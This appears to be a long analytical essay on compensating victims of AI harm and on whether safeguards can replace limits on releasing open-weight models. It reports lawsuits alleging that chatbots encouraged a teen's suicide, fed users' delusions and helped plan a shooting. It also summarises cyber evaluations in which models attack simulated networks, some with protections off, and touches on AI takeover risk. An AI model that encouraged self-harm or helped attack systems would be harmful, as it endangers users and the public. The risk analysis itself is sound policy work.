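Taking down a picture limits further harm but doesn't compensate anyone for harm already done, and many harms involve no content that could be taken down. A person who wants a wrong decision corrected or a loss repaid usually has to find out that AI was involved, obtain records, ask for a correction, complain to a regulator, sue, and then collect the money. The claim can fail at any step.

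### Finding out and obtaining records

Suppose the man who died of sepsis in the invented triage case left a widow. She knows that he waited for hours, but not that software had rated him low risk. The EU's AI Act will require organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems make or help make decisions about them, but in practice only from December 2, 2027. Victims of voice-cloning fraud are worse off, because the criminals won't tell them that the voice was cloned.

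Once she suspects the software, she needs the rating, the data behind it, the version number and the times at which staff saw it. EU data protection law lets people get a copy of their own data, normally within a month, but it doesn't cover the dead, so she has to rely on national rules about medical records. The company may refuse to explain its software because of trade secrets, or may already have deleted its logs. Incident reports to regulators would help her, but most are confidential.

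She should therefore write to the hospital and the software company as early as possible and ask them to preserve everything. Someone harmed by a chatbot should export the conversations before closing the account.

### Asking for correction and complaining

A living person can often ask for a correction first. If a bank's software rejects a loan application because it confused two people with the same name, the applicant can demand that the bank correct the data. If software alone made a decision with serious effects, EU law also lets the person affected contest it and have a human review it. Organisations often reply that an employee approved the decision, so it wasn't fully automated. The EU's highest court weakened that defence in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

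Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A person can ask the organisation that used a listed high-risk system what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right depends on the same postponed rules as the duty to inform people. An explanation may reveal a mistake, but the Act doesn't require the organisation to change its decision.

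Correcting a model is harder than correcting a bank's records. If a hosted chatbot falsely describes a man as a convicted thief, the host can at least block that answer for every user, but the developer of an open-weight model can't.

Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, anyone who believes somebody has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. Complaining is free, and the authority can demand documents that a private person would never see. But the authority decides which complaints to pursue and doesn't award compensation, and any fines go to the state.

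### Fault, defect and causation

If a company refuses to pay, the injured person normally has to sue. In a claim based on fault, they must prove that the company was careless, for instance because it skipped tests that a competent developer would have run. They can instead claim that the product was defective, which means proving that it was less safe than people were entitled to expect, however careful the manufacturer was. A defect is usually easier for an outsider to prove, because they can see what the software did but not how its developers worked.

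Both kinds of claim also require causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the fault or defect. In the triage case, the man might have died anyway. Suppose that 80 of every 100 such patients survive with prompt treatment, and 50 survive with the delay. The delay raises deaths from 20 to 50, so it accounts for 30 of the 50, or 60%. A court that asks whether the delay more likely than not caused the death would find for the widow. If only 70 would have survived with prompt treatment, the share would be 40% and she would lose. Some European courts require a probability higher than 50%, so she might lose there even at 60%.

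### The new EU rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 that left unclear whether software was a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, software counts as a product whether people install it or use it over the internet. An AI developer counts as a manufacturer, and a manufacturer is liable even when it is not at fault.

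The old rules still cover products placed on the market earlier, but if an update or continuous learning substantially changes an AI system, the changed version counts as a new product. A hosted model that its developer keeps altering could therefore come under the new rules even if it was launched years ago.

Countries had until December 9 to write the directive into national law, and some were late. Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Directives bind private companies only through national law, so an injured Austrian may at first have to rely on the older rules.

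The directive leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but makes it lighter. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in a form she can understand. The court can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them. It must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence,
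- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, which can include a rule on keeping logs, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the harm, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the model works internally. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

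A claimant normally has three years to sue, counted from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A warning label doesn't make a defective product safe. The company can't exclude its liability in its terms of use, or reduce what it owes on the grounds that a hacker exploited the defect.

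A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defence. This could be a strong defence for AI developers, who might argue that nobody could have predicted a rare failure in a network with billions of weights. But the directive's preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Courts will have to decide how to reconcile the defence with this statement, and many AI claims may depend on the answer.

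### The same death with two kinds of model

Suppose the widow's losses come to €200,000 and a vendor sold the triage software to the hospital in January 2028. In the first version, the software sends each patient's details to a model hosted by a large AI developer. In the second, the vendor built the software on an open-weight model that a university published for free.

| | Hosted model | Free open-weight model from a university |
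|---|---|---|
| Liable without fault | The vendor, and the developer if its model was defective | The vendor |
| Who may have useful records | The hospital, the vendor and the developer | The hospital and the vendor |
| A later update causes the error | The vendor, and the developer if its update made the model defective | The vendor, if it supplied or approved the update |
| The vendor goes bankrupt | She can claim the full amount from the developer if its model was defective | She has to prove that somebody else, such as the hospital, was at fault |

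In both versions, the widow can sue the vendor without working out whether the error came from the model or from the software around it. The directive makes the manufacturer of the finished product liable for defective components that it chose to build in. If the developer is liable too, she can collect full compensation from either company, and the two can divide the cost between themselves.

In the second version, the university is protected because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exclusion doesn't protect the vendor, which sells the finished product. The exclusion matters most when the vendor can't pay. If a bankrupt vendor's creditors recover 10% of what it owes them, the widow gets €20,000 of her €200,000. With the hosted model, she could still claim the other €180,000 from the developer.

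The outcome is less clear when a company, rather than a university, publishes the weights. A company can supply a model for free and still be acting commercially, and a court might decide that using free models to attract paying customers counts. The directive also describes open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone can use, modify and redistribute. Many open-weight models don't fit that description, so they may not qualify. Even if the developer can be sued, it may be able to show that the vendor introduced the defect by retraining the model.

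A hospital whose own staff built the system from downloaded weights would be responsible, as it would be under the AI Act, but here as the manufacturer.

*Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the Drupal software project, proposes dividing responsibility according to who made each choice. Model developers would be responsible for training and release, product builders for what the finished system is allowed to do, and users for deliberate misuse. This seems a fair way for companies to divide the cost of compensation among themselves. It would be a poor starting point for the widow, because she can't tell who controlled what. The directive sensibly lets her claim first from the company whose product failed.

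### Losses outside the directive

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. It drops the old €500 deductible for property damage. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination, so it provides no compensation to a person whom software wrongly refuses a job or a loan. Other laws may cover these harms.

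The same gap applies to AI agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's terms, under which customers bear the losses that the bank's AI agent causes. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries the agent causes, but not for savings it loses.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of these claims. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for cases based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

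The European Parliament is split over reviving AI liability rules. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law in an October debate, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act regulates how companies behave and doesn't give injured people a right to compensation. One Green member wants a new law to cover testing as well, which would have mattered to Hugging Face because the models that broke into its systems were not on the market.

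### American lawsuits over chatbots

American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. In the best-known early case, the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, in 2024, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to his suicide. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case continue. The court accepted that the chatbot could be treated as a product because the claims concerned its design, according to eDiscovery Today (2026). The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

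Neither point was a finding that Character.AI had caused the death. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this case and several others. The terms are not public. The families avoided years of litigation, but the settlements left no verdict or appeal ruling that later claimants could use.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is now the leading case. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

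MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge grouped the Raines' case with about a dozen others early in 2026. By December 1 there were 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. The families respond that they are suing over design choices, such as making the chatbot emotionally intimate. The new EU directive settles most of this argument by covering software that people use online. But it excludes mere information, so a European company might still argue that bad advice from a chatbot is not a product defect.

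No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable for any of these deaths, and the rulings so far are mostly about procedure. In August, for example, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the team of lawyers that will lead the coordinated cases (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

Two lawsuits allege that ChatGPT reinforced Stein-Erik Soelberg's delusions about his mother before he killed her and then himself in 2025. His estate sued in federal court and hers in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that the federal case should not be dismissed or paused for overlapping with the state case, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The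 ruling lets the federal case continue but does not decide who should win.

Another court gave a claimant some practical protection within days. A woman alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. In April, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing on May 6 (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)), a remedy that works only for a hosted model.

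Hosting a model can also make its developer easier to sue, because the logs may show what the developer knew. A woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replies that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence would be much stronger for the developer of a downloaded model.

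State governments are suing too. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight state attorneys general did so in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. That may be easier to prove than the cause of a particular death, but a victory wouldn't necessarily bring bereaved families any money. In November, four non-profit groups sued five AI developers under California's unfair competition law. The title of the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) indicates that they want a court order, not damages.

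### Collecting the money

A claimant who wins is compensated only if the defendant can pay. A large AI developer can, but a small vendor usually depends on insurance, and some insurers have started to exclude AI-related claims. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for certain policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI failures.

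Insurers worry partly about many claims arriving together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 0.1% chance per year of a €1 million AI claim. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or €10 million, and can set its premiums accordingly. If all the businesses rely on the same hosted model and fail together, the average annual cost is still €10 million, but the insurer has a 0.1% chance each year of losing €10 billion, which could bankrupt it.

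The EU directive doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance, so a vendor can be fully liable and unable to pay. A hospital buying triage software should ask the vendor for its full insurance policy, check it for AI exclusions, and make sure the limit would cover claims for several deaths. It should repeat these checks at each renewal.

### Britain's reimbursement of fraud victims

Britain requires banks to refund many victims of payment fraud, whether or not AI was involved. When a customer is tricked into sending money to a fraudster, the bank must normally refund the customer within five business days, or 35 if the bank needs more information. The rules took effect on October 7, 2024, and protect individuals, very small businesses and small charities that pay by bank transfer within the country. Victims must claim within 13 months.

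The maximum refund is £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half, so if a victim loses £100,000 and receives the maximum, each bank pays £42,500. A bank may deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, but it can do neither if the customer's vulnerability contributed to the fraud.

The Payment Systems Regulator reported that victims got back 88% of the money lost in cases covered by the rules during the first nine months. That is a good result, but the figure excludes payments abroad, most cryptocurrency losses and companies the size of Arup. It also doesn't measure prevention. UK Finance counted £257.5 million in losses from this type of fraud in the first half of 2025, 12% more than a year earlier, although the number of cases fell by 8%.

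The scheme spares victims the hardest steps in a lawsuit: identifying the fraudster, explaining how the voice was made and proving that the bank was careless. It works because every payment passes through two licensed companies that can afford to pay. Charging the receiving bank half of the reimbursement also gives it a reason to close fraudsters' accounts. Few other AI harms involve a licensed company that can both compensate the victim and act against the offender.

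### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded all the money back, often tens of thousands of euros. Software helped choose whom to investigate, partly based on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Harsh rules and officials' decisions also caused much of the harm. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

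Later that year, the Dutch data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. The parents received none of the fine, but a separate scheme, announced in December 2020, pays each recognised victim at least €30,000. Parents must show that the tax authority treated them unfairly, but they don't have to prove that an algorithm selected them or explain how it worked.

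By 2025, roughly 70,000 parents had applied and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. At €30,000 each, the basic payments alone total more than €1.2 billion. Parents who lost more can ask for an individual assessment, which has been much slower because officials have to reconstruct years of debts, lost homes and damaged careers. Thousands were still waiting for a decision in 2025, more than four years after the government promised compensation.

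A fixed sum reaches people sooner because officials have less to check, but €30,000 is too little for a family that lost its home. An organisation planning a similar scheme should hire and train assessors before it invites applications. It should also keep the two stages separate, so that a dispute about the full loss doesn't delay the first payment.

The Dutch victims at least knew who owed them money. The new EU directive would have done little for most of them, because their losses were mainly financial.

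### A compensation fund for AI harm

A fund could pay people who have nobody to sue, such as someone injured by an attack that used an anonymous derivative model. Many countries already have funds, typically paid for by motor insurers, that compensate people hit by uninsured or unidentified drivers. The directive allows EU countries to use or create compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims of defective products when nobody can be held liable or the liable company is insolvent.

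The main objection to a compensation fund is that it could weaken developers' incentive to be careful, since under a flat levy a careless developer pays no more than a careful one. The fund can reduce this problem by taking over victims' claims and suing whoever is responsible, and by charging more to companies with worse records. But it would be hard to make distant users or publishers of open-weight models contribute, so hosted services would probably pay for some harm they had no part in.

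A fund also has to decide which injuries to cover. If applicants must prove that AI caused their loss, they face the same problem as in court. If they don't have to, the fund becomes a general scheme for victims of crime or accidents. That may be fairer, but it costs far more, and AI companies have good reason to object to paying for all of it.

A fund is easiest to justify for serious physical injuries where a court or regulator has already established that an AI product failed and the company can't pay. For fraud, extending the British approach to more kinds of payment would help more people, because the victim only has to show that the payment was fraudulent. A fund for every harm linked to AI would require thousands of individual investigations, and the Dutch experience suggests that applicants could wait years.

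## Judging whether safeguards can replace limits on release

A developer may argue that it need not withhold a model's weights because DNA suppliers screen orders, banks check payments and platforms take down abusive pictures. This argument is sometimes sound, depending on which harm is at stake, how much release adds to it and how well the safeguards work today.

### Five questions

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for estimating marginal risk. An assessor describes the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, the ease of building new defences, and the remaining uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

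The method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of openness and risks nobody has thought of yet. Someone making that decision could ask five questions.

1. What exactly is the harm? The answer should name the attackers, their resources and their method. "Cyber risk" is too broad, because finding flaws in a browser and writing malware call for different defences.
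2. What would release add? This needs a stated alternative, such as a hosted release or the open-weight models that people can already download. A model that repeats what is in an encyclopaedia adds little.
3. Which safeguards work today, and how many cases do they cover?
4. Is their effect large enough to offset what release adds?
5. If the estimate is wrong, can anyone undo the decision?

The result can depend on the alternative chosen in the second question. Suppose each new open-weight model raises a harm by 20% over the previous one. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but after ten releases the harm is about six times as large. An assessor should therefore also compare each model with what was available on a fixed date.

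### Calculating expected harm

The fourth question needs a rough calculation. Expected harm is the average harm over a period:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × loss per success × share not repaired

In a hypothetical fraud, criminals using a hosted model make 200 attempts a year. Of these, 10% succeed, each success costs the victim €10,000, and half of the money is never recovered, so the expected harm is €100,000 a year. If the developer publishes the weights and attempts rise to 1,000 a year, the expected harm rises to €500,000.

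Now suppose callback checks halve the chance of success to 5%, and banks freeze stolen money faster, so that only 35% of it is never recovered. Together, these safeguards cut the harm per attempt by 65%.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | €100,000 | €500,000 | €400,000 | 5 |
| With safeguards | €35,000 | €175,000 | €140,000 | 5 |

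The safeguards have made open release easier to justify, because its benefits now have to outweigh €140,000 of added harm instead of €400,000. But open release is still five times as harmful as hosting, because the safeguards reduce harm by the same proportion in both cases. Even with safeguards, open release does more harm than hosting does without them.

The safeguards would have to remove 80% of the harm per attempt to bring the harm of open release down to €100,000. In general, if release multiplies attempts by *m*, the safeguards have to remove 1 − 1/*m* of the harm per attempt, which is half if attempts double and 90% if they rise tenfold.

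The ratio changes if a safeguard works better under one release regime than another. For example, incident response usually works better for a hosted model. If safeguards removed 65% of the harm from the hosted model but only 50% from the open-weight one, the totals would be €35,000 and €250,000, a ratio of about seven.

The last term in the formula depends on whose losses are being counted. When a British bank refunds a fraud victim, the victim recovers the loss, but the criminal still has the stolen money and the banks have covered the refund. An assessor should count the refund when estimating harm to victims but not when estimating the cost to society.

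### Shared failures and rare catastrophes

Multiplying the effects of several safeguards assumes that they fail independently. Suppose a dangerous request has to pass three checks, each of which misses 20% of such requests. If the misses are independent, 0.8% of dangerous requests get through. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that a single fault, such as a flaw in software that all three checks use, disables them together. The average share that gets through is then about 5.8%, roughly seven times as much.

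Averages are also a poor guide to rare catastrophes. A 0.1% chance per year of a pandemic that kills 30 million people means 30,000 expected deaths a year, though about 99 decades out of 100 would pass without one. Even if the true chance were 1% a year, or 300,000 expected deaths a year, ten quiet years would be unsurprising. Experience therefore can't correct a bad estimate until it is too late. For such harms, it seems wiser to set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe than to let everyday benefits offset the risk.

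### What it costs to be wrong

A reversible decision doesn't need such a good estimate. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring €100 million a year in benefits for three years, with a 20% chance of also causing €400 million a year in harm. Publishing now is worth €60 million on average, which is €300 million in benefits minus 20% of €1.2 billion in harm.

If six months of restricted testing would reveal whether the harm is real, the developer could wait and publish the model only if the harm is not real. Waiting gives an 80% chance of two and a half years of benefits, worth €200 million on average. If the developer could recall the model, releasing it at once and withdrawing it after six months if necessary would be slightly better, at €210 million. But nobody can recall published weights, so waiting is much better here.

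Waiting to release a model achieves far less if another developer will publish an equally capable one in the meantime, so how long that usually takes is central to the debate.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

The best evidence on the gap between open-weight and closed models concerns cyber attacks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published its first public estimate of this gap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025.

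AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. The easiest tasks suited someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, and the hardest suited an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

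The second test was a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model had to attack without help. The range, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

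The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so its tests probably underestimate them slightly. But its ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a good score doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-protected company. The results also can't be applied to biology or other fields.

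Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 the same month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

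Kimi K3 did worse at turning known flaws into working attacks. In 41 tasks based on the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target. The best closed models did so in about 20. Averages can therefore hide an important difference, because this last step lets an attacker take over a machine.

By December, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up at hacking with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered only to vetted partners. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, four and five months after Mythos 5 came out. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two on three new cyber ranges with stronger security. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that, on a small company network,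 Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to show that either model is better. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, and the model refused none of the tasks.

Other estimates are similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines several cyber tests, and finds GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model. For general ability, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3. Some of the variation comes from the choice of tests, so planners should use a range of estimates and prepare for the shortest lags.

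### Preparation time and adaptation buffers

AISI calls this gap preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have anything as good. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner had earlier proposed a similar idea, the adaptation buffer, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

Toner distinguishes two aims a limit might have. The first is to control the world's most capable models, whatever they can do. This is feasible for a while, because few organisations can afford the huge numbers of advanced chips needed to train them. The second is to keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from anyone who might misuse it. This gets harder every year, because the cost of reproducing any given level of performance falls quickly. Toner observes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run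 on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

Toner compares controlling a fixed AI capability to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where building one takes less uranium each year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on the AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective over time. Toner therefore opposes trying to stop its spread indefinitely, and wants governments to use the time before it spreads to strengthen defences.

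An adaptation buffer can be longer than the gap between closed and open-weight models, because it starts when people can clearly foresee the capability. Suppose testers predict in January that models will soon be able to attack a type of control system. A closed model can do it by July, and an open-weight model by December. Owners of these systems have 11 months to prepare before the open-weight release if they act on the forecast, but only five if they wait for the closed model to demonstrate the attack. If repairs take 18 months, owners who start in January will still be exposed for seven months after the open-weight release.

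Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back the weights of their most capable models for longer, which Toner supports, or testers can lengthen it by getting better at predicting what is coming. Better forecasts are easier to agree on because they restrict nobody.

Toner accepts that the approach could fail. AI might advance so fast that several threats arrive at once, or critical infrastructure might prove too hard to fix in time. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She excludes the risk of people losing control of AI systems, because society has no experience of adapting to that.

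The next buffer, the time before open-weight models catch up with the newest closed ones, has already started. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two closed OpenAI models, with their cyber protections switched off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed on it. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one could match the OpenAI models in the first half of 2027. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

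### Cyber attacks

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no criminals who had successfully used one for this, and they assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers and invest in using them. The judgment was reasonable for the models of that time but no longer holds.

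Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that had been published for Firefox but had not yet reached users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. This was a controlled test, and an attacker would still have to lure people to a malicious web page. But the attacks worked on a browser that updates itself, which ought to be among the easiest software to protect. Browser makers can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

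The value of limiting release depends on the model. Releasing another open-weight model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro would add little risk, since anyone can already download that one. Publishing the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra would add much more, because it can break into networks that Kimi K3.1 Pro can't.

Safeguards might replace limits on release for organisations that can install fixes within days. They can't yet replace them for volunteer-run software, where most of the flaws reported through Project Glasswing were still unpatched in November. Delaying a release by a few months is useful for those projects, provided somebody uses the time to help them with repairs.

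### Biological misuse

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 essay, offers one of the few public estimates of biological risk. It estimates that publishing the weights of models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than if such models existed only in hosted form with strong protections.

The estimate rests mostly on a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people by the essay's count. The essay puts the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. At exactly 0.1%, the expected toll would be 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would require a chance of about 0.33% or a deadlier disease. The author stresses that the figure is very uncertain and depends heavily on the number of competent terrorists.

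In the author's view, much better DNA screening could remove most of this risk until models can help design new weapons. Removing virology from the training data might cut the risk by half or two-thirds. But screening can reduce the risk only if it works, and nearly all the suppliers in Esvelt's test shipped the influenza fragments his team ordered.

Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. They also point out that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack. However, those studies tested much weaker models than today's. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks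 and refused none of them.

The essay concludes that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm. The author estimates a roughly 30% chance that AI systems take control from humanity, and thinks open weights would reduce that risk by helping outside researchers study how models work and by making the public more aware of what models can do. The author doesn't campaign for release, and would oppose it for models that could speed up AI research by about 50% or survive and copy themselves without human help.

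Someone who thinks a takeover is much less likely, or that outside research would do little to prevent it, should reach the opposite conclusion from the same estimate of deaths. The essay also accepts that the case for publishing would be much weaker if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Such access seems the better option here because it would provide much of the research benefit without giving the weights to everyone, and an error that starts a pandemic can't be undone. A limit on release is therefore justified for models that clearly help amateurs, at least until nearly all DNA suppliers screen their orders well.

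### Intimate images and fraud

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that open-weight image models already posed a considerable marginal risk, because people could fine-tune them to imitate a particular person. They thought it was too late to stop general-purpose image models from spreading, but that a crackdown on models made specifically for sexual fakes was feasible and justified.

Holding back the next general-purpose image model would therefore do little to reduce this harm unless that model were much better or easier to use than existing ones. Hosting a model is not enough either, since Grok was hosted and still produced millions of sexualised images. Takedown rules reduce how many people see a picture, but those who have already seen it will remember it. Neither safeguards nor limits on release are adequate alone against this harm, and the most useful restrictions apply to specialised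 models, nudifier apps and hosted services without proper filters.

Safeguards have the best chance of replacing limits on release when the harm is fraud. Kapoor and colleagues point out that email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. Similarly, a callback check works against any cloned voice. If a company's staff follow the callback rule nine times out of ten, and it works whenever they do, the rule removes 90% of the harm per attempt, which would more than offset a fivefold rise in attempts.

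The case for relying on safeguards looks weaker for an elderly person who gets a call in a grandchild's cloned voice and has never heard of a callback rule. But limiting new models would hardly help that person either, since criminals already have voice-cloning tools. Most fraud losses are also small enough for banks to repay, so a mistaken release decision is much less serious than in biology.

### Resilience, limits or openness

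People who put resilience first argue that defences work wherever an attacker's model came from. A patched server resists attacks whether the attacker uses a stolen model, a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model from a country that ignores other countries' limits. Toner adds that long-term controls on access would threaten people's freedom. Lawfare reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, has called on organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, and agrees with the alliance's premise that governments can no longer keep these capabilities from malicious users. The argument for putting resilience first is convincing for capabilities that have already spread, but weaker where no adequate defence exists and a developer can still choose not to publish.

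Supporters of limits want developers to show that a model is safe enough before they publish its weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose several tiers of release, with more openness for models whose risks the developer has shown it can manage. They warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that people might not discover that they had passed a dangerous threshold until someone had misused a published model. They also propose investing in public preparedness.

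The main weakness of limits on release is that one developer can freely publish what another considers too dangerous. Governments have few ways to prevent this, and an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline can't recall weights that are already public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

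Supporters of open release argue that defenders need strong models too, and can adapt an open-weight model to their own systems without being bound by a provider's rules. Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model when commercial models refused to help it investigate the July intrusion. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default, and restrict them only on good evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Otherwise, it warns, everyone will depend on a few large companies for an essential technology.

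That commentary also claimed in August 2025 that the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages. The 2026 cyber tests have made that claim out of date, though tests on simulated networks don't measure how much real harm has followed.

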